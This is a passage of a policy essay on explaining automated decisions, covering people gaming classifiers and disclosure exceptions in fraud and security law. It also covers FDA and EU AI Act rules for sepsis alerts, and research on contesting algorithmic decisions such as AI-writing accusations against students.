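If fraudsters can easily take 0.1 off their scores, a bank can lower its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 to catch them again, but it will then flag more honest customers too. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*: as an institution protects itself better against gaming, people who deserve a good result have to do more to get one. So part of the argument for secrecy is that it protects honest customers.

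People do game rules once they learn them. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could get social benefits. Once local officials had the formula, the number of households dropped sharply at the cut-off, with an excess on the eligible side. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money by changing how they used their phones to suit a formula. When participants knew the rule, a formula that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to fake did better than an ordinary one.

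Both studies involved a full formula and a reward that many people wanted. A letter about one person's payments reveals much less, and that information may become outdated. A consultant quoted by American Banker describes monitoring models whose thresholds and variables keep changing as the models learn.

Evasion can also leave a detectable pattern. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and the limit is public, so some people split their deposits to stay below it. Congress made that a crime in 1986, and banks now look for runs of deposits just below the limit. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of evasion. Disclosure does harm only if people can alter the input without altering the conduct behind it, and if the alteration leads to a wrong decision. It does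 no harm, for example, if a customer avoids alerts by no longer forwarding stolen money.

Secrecy also works badly against organised groups, because they can learn from the alerts themselves. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss showed how terrorists could defeat the profiling system that American airports then used. In an invented example, an airport searches the 6% of passengers who match a secret profile and another 2% picked at random. A group sends its members on harmless flights first. Anyone who isn't searched knows that he doesn't match the profile, so his chance of being searched on the day of the attack is only about 2%. If the airport had picked all 8% at random, he would have learned nothing from the practice flights and his chance of being searched would have been 8%. A gang with 50 mule accounts can learn in the same way from which ones the bank closes,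 but an honest customer whose only account is closed without explanation has nothing to compare it with.

The risk therefore varies with what the explanation contains. In the letter to Tomasz, the suspended courier, the counterfactual was the dangerous sentence because a dishonest courier could learn from "with three or fewer distant deliveries" how many meals he can steal. Tomasz would have lost little if the platform had withheld the counterfactual and the 200-metre limit but sent him the list of his deliveries. The research on gaming does not justify withholding the whole explanation because a threshold is sensitive, so an organisation that does this needs a further argument.

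### Fraud exceptions in the GDPR and California

Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national legislation to restrict the rights discussed earlier, including access to the logic involved, for purposes such as national security and the prevention of crime. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. The legislation must set out the restriction's scope and the safeguards against abuse. An organisation can't create its own restriction by citing fraud prevention in its terms of service.

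Recital 157 of the European Union regulation says that letting people see any information related to a money-laundering report would seriously undermine enforcement, and that restrictions under Article 23 "might therefore be justified". Under that wording, lawmakers still have to make the case for a restriction. For ordinary fraud detection, the outcome is harder to predict. A Hague court accepted bunq's argument that an explanation could help people get round its system, but Amsterdam judges rejected the secrecy objections of Uber and Ola. Trade secrets are a separate matter, which an authority or court must weigh case by case.

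California's exception is narrower. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, that a business makes without human involvement. By 1 January 2027, businesses must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out in many cases and explain a decision on request. The explanation must let the person understand how the technology processed their information to produce its output and how the business used that output.

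An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for security, fraud prevention or safety. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency deleted that exception as unnecessary because it had meant it only for profiling at work, in education or in public places, which the final rules no longer cover separately. A business can still refuse a request it believes is fraudulent, and it need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to change the decision.

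The agency then limited what businesses must disclose. They may leave trade secrets and certain information about security, fraud prevention or safety out of both the advance notice and the answer to a request. In the answer, this exception covers the logic and how the business used the output, but not why it used the technology. People therefore keep their rights when a business uses a fraud detector, which is better than exempting fraud detectors altogether, but they cannot easily tell whether the missing detail was really sensitive. Bank customers will gain little in any case, because the underlying privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law.

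### The essence of a security case

Security agencies can have stronger reasons than banks to withhold an explanation. An explanation may include information that only one person could have supplied, and so put that person's life at risk. European judges accept this, but they still require that the flagged person receive a minimum explanation.

In *ZZ* (C-300/11), decided in 2013, the CJEU held that a court must ensure that an EU citizen barred from a member state for security reasons learns at least the essence of the grounds for the decision. ZZ, a citizen of France and Algeria, had lived in Britain with his British wife since 1990. In 2005, after he had left for Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence and barred him from returning on security grounds. A special immigration tribunal heard part of his appeal in secret and dismissed it, acknowledging that he had learned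 little of the case against him.

The judges required the government to prove to an independent court that full disclosure would harm state security. If the court disagrees and the government still won't disclose the material, the court must decide the case using only the material the person has seen. The government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger someone or reveal an investigative method, but it must still tell the person the essence of the grounds. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal held that this minimum disclosure is required even when national security is at stake.

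The House of Lords had reached a similar result in *AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about control orders, which imposed long curfews on terrorism suspects and limited whom they could meet. Following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, the judges held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. If the case against a suspect rests mainly on secret evidence, disclosing only general assertions is not enough.

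Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling but thought it wrong, because a judge may sometimes be sure that nothing the suspect could say would make a difference. Lord Phillips gave the good answer that the government needed only reasonable suspicion, and such suspicion can rest on a misreading of facts that the suspect could innocently explain. Most automated alerts can be mistaken in the same way. The government later revoked the orders against AF and another suspect rather than disclose more, so the rule did harm security if the suspicions were right.

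The government does not always have to disclose the essence of the secret evidence it relies on. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed the Home Office to use secret evidence without disclosing its essence to an immigration officer who claimed he had lost his security clearance because of discrimination. The judges saw less at stake in a claim for compensation than in a restriction on liberty.

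American courts weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the government's interest in secrecy, and have set no fixed minimum for what must be disclosed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people who could not board flights sued over the government's No Fly List. They had used the official complaints procedure, but the government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor give reasons. Judge Anna Brown, in Oregon, applied the *Mathews* test and found that the procedure violated due process because officials could list someone on reasonable suspicion and the person had no chance to correct a one-sided record. She suggested that the government provide unclassified summaries or disclose material to lawyers with security clearance.

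The government soon told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the No Fly List. In 2015 it began telling listed citizens and permanent residents their status when they complained about being denied boarding. It also gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons when it thinks it can. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that this was enough for the remaining plaintiffs, although they had not received all the reasons or the underlying evidence. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the list, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same conduct.

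Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows that secrecy can hide a simple mistake for years. Ibrahim was a doctoral student at Stanford when police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, an error the government could have disclosed to her without exposing any informant. She sued in 2006 and won in 2014, and the government fought disclosure throughout.

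### Substitutes for telling the flagged person

When the flagged person can't see the reasons, somebody else can examine them. One method is indirect access, in which a data protection authority checks the file on the person's behalf. The European Union regulation relies on this for money-laundering reports. Under recital 157, the authority can tell the customer that it has made the necessary checks and whether the bank handled her data lawfully. But a bank can comply with data protection law and still suspect the wrong person, and the authority need not tell her what the suspicion was.

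A Belgian man was refused a security clearance because he had attended ten demonstrations. He asked the body that oversees police data to check his records, and it replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks. In 2023 the CJEU held that he could challenge such a reply in court, and that the court must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it. Without that right, nobody outside the oversight body could tell how carefully it had checked.

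A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who represents the person in secret hearings, as happened in ZZ's case. She can see the evidence, challenge it and argue that the government should disclose more of it. But once she has seen it, she generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. If the file says that he met a recruiter on a certain evening, she can't ask him where he was. Fifty-seven British special advocates told the government in 2011 that secret hearings were inherently unfair and did not work effectively, even with their help. Few people see both sides of the process as they did, but their judgement doesn't show how often it goes wrong.

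Regulators and special advocates have the same limitation. They can notice a faulty rule or a document that contradicts itself, but they don't know that a burst of payments was a collection for a funeral. In a 2022 case about a Syrian refugee whom Hungary considered a security threat, the CJEU held that a court's access to the file could not replace access by the person concerned or his adviser. The refugee had to receive at least the substance of the grounds and be able to use it in his defence.

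## Explaining alerts to the professionals who act on them

The arguments for secrecy hardly apply on a hospital ward, because a patient gains nothing by evading a sepsis alert. She may be too ill to read a statement of reasons, and she would already have had the antibiotics by the time she could contest a false alarm. The nurse or doctor who reviews the alert is the last person who can stop it before it affects her. Supporters of explaining alerts to reviewers therefore conclude that the reviewer needs the explanation most.

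They make the same argument about banks and benefits offices. An explanation sent to a customer usually arrives after the bank has frozen her account, but one shown to the analyst can prevent the freeze. The analyst also sees hundreds of alerts and can learn which reasons tend to be wrong. HMRC lost the chance to catch errors in advance when it suspended child benefit before anyone had checked payroll records.

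Professionals overturn many automated results when they review them. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is piloting software that screens requests for treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. However, the software wasn't looking for rare events, and the figures don't show whether explanations helped the clinicians.

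### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, software meant for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises professionals. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software must meet them all:

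1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

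Under the fourth condition, a developer has to explain its software to get the exemption. A developer with an opaque model can still sell it, but as a regulated device. The reasoning seems to be that the FDA has less need to examine software whose recommendations a doctor can check.

The FDA (2026) revised its guidance on the test on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It recommends that developers state which professionals and patients the software is for, which inputs it needs and how to obtain them. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and give enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her own patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The most useful information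 should come first. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the test in other ways.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases and discloses its purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. The decision isn't urgent. The program still fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. But a program that tracks how far patients with chronic lung disease walk each day can pass. It compares the patient with similar people and warns the doctor about days with no step data.

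The January revision also relaxed the third condition. The FDA still treats software that gives one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as failing this condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this policy can cover a single risk score.

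### Alarms that leave no time to review

Sepsis alarms don't benefit from the change. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. Such software fails the fourth condition however well the developer explains it, because the FDA thinks a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert. The agency also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to be worse in urgent situations.

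In 2022 the FDA said that sepsis predictors should be classed as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new version moves the discussion of urgency from the third condition to the fourth but still doesn't define "time-critical". A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition. But an FDA official said at the March briefing that not every program predicting harm within 24 hours fails it, so a developer whose model warns of sepsis a day ahead can't be sure which rules apply.

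The FDA underestimates what a clinician can check in a few minutes, though it is right that nobody will read a validation study while a patient is deteriorating. The 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of specialists, recommended antibiotics within an hour for patients in shock. For patients with possible sepsis but no shock, they allowed up to three hours and advised doctors to use that time to investigate. A doctor can confirm a blood pressure reading well within that time. Doctors need the facts about their patient at the bedside, but someone else can review how the developer tested the model before the hospital starts using it.

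### The disclosure rules that end in December

Separate American rules were supposed to provide that background information, but the government is about to remove them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals. Since January 2025, a certified system that came with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who developed and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks.

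ONC published its repeal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. The source attributes remain compulsory until it takes effect on 28 December 2026. The repeal also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes this duty as including checks on whether a model's performance drifts over time.

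ONC's main reason for proposing to remove the descriptions was that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

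The critics have the better argument. A hospital committee could use the attributes to decide whether a sepsis model suited its patients, and later to compare the developer's promises with the results, even if no nurse opened the page. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. The FDA will not necessarily help those hospitals, because many of the tools built into record systems fall outside its review.

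### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires explanations for professionals who use high-risk systems, even when a decision is urgent. Sepsis software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs independent assessment before sale.

Article 13 covers what the provider, the company behind the system, must tell the deployer, here the hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, the accuracy to expect and what could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and the input data it needs. The Act is vaguer about explaining individual alerts. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable",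 so a provider could argue that its model has no such ability.

Article 14 weakens that argument. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a night nurse need not understand the model as well as the hospital's data scientists do. But a score of 31 with nothing to show what produced it would give her little to interpret.

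Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that expects nurses to respond to every alert and disciplines those who dismiss one has not given them that authority. The hospital must also follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

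Hospitals will have to wait for these rights, because the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products only from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is eight months later than for the sensitive uses in Annex III. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products these articles apply to directly, leaving similar requirements to be introduced through device law. Bank analysts generally can't rely on the articles, because the Act does not treat detecting financial fraud as high-risk.

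### What sepsis alerts have achieved

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the first Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught 33% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

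A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. The model ranked 87% of these pairs correctly when the study used scores from the whole hospital stay. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it ranked 53% correctly, barely better than chance. The model may have been detecting doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. An explanation that listed "blood culture ordered" as the top reason would show the doctor that the alert was based mostly on her own suspicion.

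Epic has since updated the model. In the 2026 test at four health systems described earlier, Wong and colleagues found that the new version was better at telling patients with sepsis from others, but even at the best site about three in four alerts were false. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools on 2.3 million patients and found modest performance overall.

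Other systems avoid some of these false alarms by monitoring fewer people. In April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, as a medical device. Doctors use it on patients they already suspect have an infection, among whom sepsis is far more common than on an ordinary ward.

Some of the best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a very simple system. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) report a trial on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, where the alerts were switched on ward by ward in a random order. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. After adjustment for other differences, patients' risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts on. A nurse could check the three signs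 in a couple of minutes. The trial shows that a useful alert can be easy to explain, though it did not test whether the alerts worked because they were so easy to check.

### What a clinician needs at the bedside

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation, and at 02:15 her nurse receives the message "Sepsis risk score 31: consider treatment". The nurse can't tell whether the score reflects an infection or a loose sensor. The invented alert below would give the nurse more useful information.

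| | What the alert shows | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heart rate 118 and breathing rate 24, both taken at 02:10 | Take them again, since the patient had just walked back from the bathroom |
| Trend | Score up from 12 to 31 in four hours, mostly because of heart rate | Look for what changed, such as a missed dose of painkillers |
| Missing data | No lactate result; last white-cell count 26 hours old | Ask the doctor to order both blood tests |
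| Precision | 9 of this ward's last 60 alerts were sepsis | Take the alert seriously without assuming that it is right |

Lactate builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. A missing lactate result matters because a model often fills the gap with a typical value, which can make an untested patient look healthier than she is.

The FDA's guidance covers the inputs and the missing data well. Neither the guidance nor the AI Act expressly requires the precision figure in the last row, and the developer can't supply it because precision varies so much between hospitals. The hospital has to follow up its own alerts and count how many were correct. With only 60 alerts, the resulting estimate is rough. Nine correct alerts give a precision of 15%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. A small ward might get a better estimate by combining its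 results with those of similar wards.

### The patient's own right to an explanation

A patient may never learn that software flagged her, and the laws that help her doctor do little for her. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for the uses listed in Annex III. A sepsis alert on an ordinary ward is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so the patient can't use Article 86 to ask about it. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient harmed because software placed her too low in the queue could ask for an explanation once the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

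The GDPR's right to an explanation is unlikely to help a patient if a doctor made a real decision about her treatment. She can still request the personal data the hospital holds about her, which would normally include the score. American patients can also request their records, but they have no general federal right to an explanation of an alert. The American exemption from device regulation discourages developers from addressing patients directly, because the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device.

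France has gone further since 2021, when its public health code began requiring a professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, learns how the professional interprets the result. The same article requires the system's designers to make its workings explainable to users. This division of work is sensible, since a doctor can't tell her patient what triggered an alert if the software doesn't show her.

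Talking to the patient also improves the review. A patient who hears that her heart rate set off the alert may reply that it is always fast, or that she stopped taking her heart medicine yesterday. The case for relying on reviewers is strongest in medicine because the reviewer can question the flagged person and both want the right diagnosis. A bank analyst may never speak to the customer, and the bank risks more by missing a money launderer than by closing an honest customer's account. An explanation that satisfies the analyst is therefore a poor substitute for one the customer can respond to.

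## Giving people evidence of error instead of an account of the model

A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can take the patient's pulse again, but a student whose university accuses her of cheating because of a software score has nothing similar to check. An accurate account of how the software produced the score will not clear her, because she needs evidence that the score is wrong in her case. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore want the law to give people such evidence, and they think an account of the model is a poor substitute.

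*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It distinguishes contestation from recourse. A rejected loan applicant who pays off a credit card and applies again is using recourse. She accepts that the refusal was right and changes her circumstances to get a better decision next time. An applicant who contests the refusal argues that it was wrong, because she would have repaid the loan. Most research on explanation methods has been about recourse, which is little use to an honest bank customer flagged as a money mule, because it would tell her how to avoid another flag rather than help her show that this one was wrong.

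### What makes a decision correct

A school wants to know whether a student cheated. Write y = 1 if she did and y = 0 if she didn't. The school can't observe y, so it estimates a probability from features x, such as her answers, and accuses her if the probability is above a threshold τ. Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions, where 1 means an accusation:

| Decision | Formula | Meaning |
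|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Accuse only students who cheated |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Accuse students whose true features x make cheating likely enough, where p is the true probability |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Accuse students whose recorded features x̃ get a high enough score from the model p̂ |

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). If an honest student has features that nearly always go with cheating, the accusation against her is epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

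The school sets both standards, its aims and the risk of error it has chosen to accept. A student can use the framework to show that the school hasn't kept to them, but not to argue that τ is too low or that the school should allow AI in exams. Relying on the school's own standards helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a school is more likely to give way to a student who shows that it has broken its own rule.

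### Why a strange explanation does not overturn a decision

In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued that people can use explanations to find errors by comparing them with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model trained on 800 German credit records. The model rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be the rejection at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382, and the explanation doesn't show which. (The model was deliberately crude. It was right 68% of the time, and approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.)

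They prove the point more generally with an invented model. A single feature x runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of cheating equals x, and the threshold τ is 0.5, so the school should accuse every student whose x is above 0.5. The faulty model gives a score of 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is 0.5 or more. It therefore accuses students between 0.25 and 0.75 and clears everyone else. For example, a student at 0.74 gets a score of 0.52 and is accused.

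A counterfactual explanation would tell her that she would not have been accused at 0.76. Two students this similar should get the same decision, so one decision is wrong. In this case it is the decision not to accuse the other student, because the school should accuse both.

LIME approximates a complex model near one person's case with a simple weighted sum. It would show that a higher x lowers the score, although a higher x actually makes cheating more likely. The model has the direction of this effect wrong, but the accusation is still correct.

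Anchors, a third method, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision, such as "x is between 0.25 and 0.75". Anyone who knows that students below 0.5 should go free can see that this condition covers some of them, but the student at 0.74 isn't one of them. The argument is less convincing for Anchors than for the other methods, because the paper's counterexample works only for a student outside the rule about those below 0.5. If a reliable rule implies that the student herself should go free, the accusation against her is wrong, but she doesn't need Anchors to show that.

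All three methods can therefore reveal an error near a person's case. But most models make some errors, so a school could accept this evidence and still keep its decision.

### Three students accused of cheating

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision: equally good models that disagree, wrong data about the person, and facts the model left out. Suppose a university's software scores take-home essays for signs that AI wrote them, and the university accuses every student who scores above 0.80.

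Marta scores 0.83. The university trains 100 models on the same past cases, changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. All 100 are about equally accurate overall, but 62 put Marta above the threshold and 38 put her below it. Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity and the group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

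If Marta's features really do justify an accusation, 38 of the models are wrong about her. If they don't, 62 are wrong. Either way, the chance that a model trained like this gets her case wrong is at least

θ = min(0.62, 0.38) = 38%.

This is a good reason to look at Marta's essay again, but a weaker reason to clear her. The figure measures how unreliable the training process is in her case, not the probability that she is innocent, and it is defined so that it can never exceed 50%. If honest students were wrongly labelled as cheats in the past cases, all 100 models may make the same mistake, and the resulting θ of zero would be falsely reassuring. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical models, recommends sending unstable cases to a human. It also cites Creel and Hellman's philosophical objection that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong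 in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one.

The result also depends on which models count as equally good. The usual definition, according to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), includes every model whose error rate on test data is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include models that come from the same selection process, so that the set also reflects what the developers know about the subject. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every such model is generally impractical, so the university has to draw a sample. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites findings that the way developers prepare the data strongly affects how many models qualify and how much they differ. A university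 that wanted to find little disagreement could therefore sample only models built in nearly the same way.

Idris scores 0.91, mostly because the log records only 11 minutes with his essay open. The exam platform had crashed and logged only his last session. He had worked for 190 minutes, and when the university enters that figure, the score falls to 0.42. This is the strongest of the three grounds, because the university can't reject the new score without casting doubt on the model it used to accuse him. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to find such errors by seeing the data held about them and having "what-if access", which lets them run the model a limited number of times with different inputs.

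Jun scores 0.88. His data are correct and nearly all of the 100 models agree. But he wrote the essay in another program and pasted it in, and he has two weeks of saved drafts, which the model has no feature for. Suppose that, among students with his features, honest ones are 20 times as likely as cheats to have drafts like these. Before anyone sees the drafts, the odds that he cheated are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1. Dividing by 20 gives about 0.37 to 1, a probability of 27%, well below the threshold. The drafts are what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. In practice nobody knows the ratio, so Jun would have to persuade someone that his drafts matter.

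They support this third ground with a theorem that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. As stated, the theorem holds only when the threshold is 0.5. If 200 students each have an 85% chance of having cheated and the threshold is 0.80, the university accuses them all, and 30 accusations are false. Suppose new evidence splits them into 100 students at 95% and 100 at 75%. The university now accuses only the first hundred, five of them falsely, but it misses 75 cheats, so its errors rise from 30 to 80. Weighting the errors repairs the theorem. A threshold of 0.80 implies that one false accusation is as bad as four missed cheats, and on that scale the total harm falls from 120 to 95. The repaired version still favours Jun, since the new evidence cuts false accusations from 30 to five.

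For alerts about rare events, overruling evidence is probably the most important of the three. In the example with 9,990 false alerts and 900 correct ones, a bank that acts on every alert has in effect accepted a very low τ. If its model estimates probabilities well, the bank was right by its own standard to flag most of those honest customers. Their data are accurate and other good models would flag them too, so only a fact from outside the model, such as an invoice or proof of a collection for a funeral, can clear them.

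### Evidence in real disputes

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, was in a position like Marta's. His professor reported him after the detection service Turnitin rated his essay 100% AI-generated. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both put the chance that AI had written it at 0%. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Nassau County Supreme Court annulled the university's finding, partly because the official who rejected his appeal had not considered those results.

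The case gives only limited support to multiplicity as a ground of challenge. The judge also relied on an email in which the professor weakened his own accusation, on Newby's lack of an adviser, and on the fact that the same official made the first decision and heard the appeal. Nobody had shown that the three detectors were equally accurate. According to Newsday, the family spent six figures on legal costs to reverse a finding whose only immediate penalty was a plagiarism workshop.

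In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, claimants who got at least some evidence about the system's inputs, outputs or logic won 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Claimants with evidence won 94% of cases where the explanation was detailed and 94% where there was none. The four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

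These figures fit the argument but don't prove it. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case makes it easier to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. A single researcher also coded every case and, in borderline ones, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants could therefore count as having evidence because their case was good.

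### Whether the GDPR already grants this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans already have legal rights to all this. They qualify the claim with "may arguably" in the heading of their legal section, but not in their conclusion. The text of the GDPR supports some of these rights much more strongly than others.

The GDPR's rights of access and correction support Idris best. Article 15 entitles him to a copy of his personal data and Article 16 to have mistakes in it corrected, whether or not a human took part in the decision. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU applied the equivalent rights in the GDPR's predecessor to exam scripts. The court said a candidate can't use the right of correction to improve wrong answers, but might use it if someone had mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him. A faulty log looks much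 more like a mixed-up script than a wrong answer. However, correcting the log does not automatically reverse the accusation.

Jun can also send in his drafts if the decision was solely automated, because Article 22(3) gives him the right to express his point of view. The article does not specify how much weight the university must give the drafts.

What-if access, which would let people test how different data changes the result, is harder to find in the GDPR's text. Article 15(1)(h) gives people "information" but does not mention letting them run the model. The closest support is the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company might describe how different data would have changed the result, but the company would choose which differences to describe.

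Marta's claim is the weakest. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The university never applied the other 99 models to her and may not even have trained them. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on Recital 71, under which organisations should make sure that "the risk of errors is minimised". But the recital is not binding, and it covers how organisations should build and run their systems rather than what they must disclose. An organisation could use 100 models to reduce its errors and comply without telling Marta their results. Stewart reads the current law more narrowly and finds that the right to contest gives people only explanations in practice, so courts or lawmakers would have to extend it to cover testing.

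### When a counterfactual can be enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about most counterfactuals but make an exception. A counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be grounds for a challenge on its own, even if the model was accurate, because the employer should not have used race at all. Freiesleben and colleagues don't cover such cases because they deliberately leave discrimination aside.

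Huang and Grote also require only enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. This is a better standard for Marta's 38 dissenting models, and for strange explanations like the one about the German loan. A person who has to prove the error before anyone will look at her case will usually fail, because the organisation holds most of the evidence.

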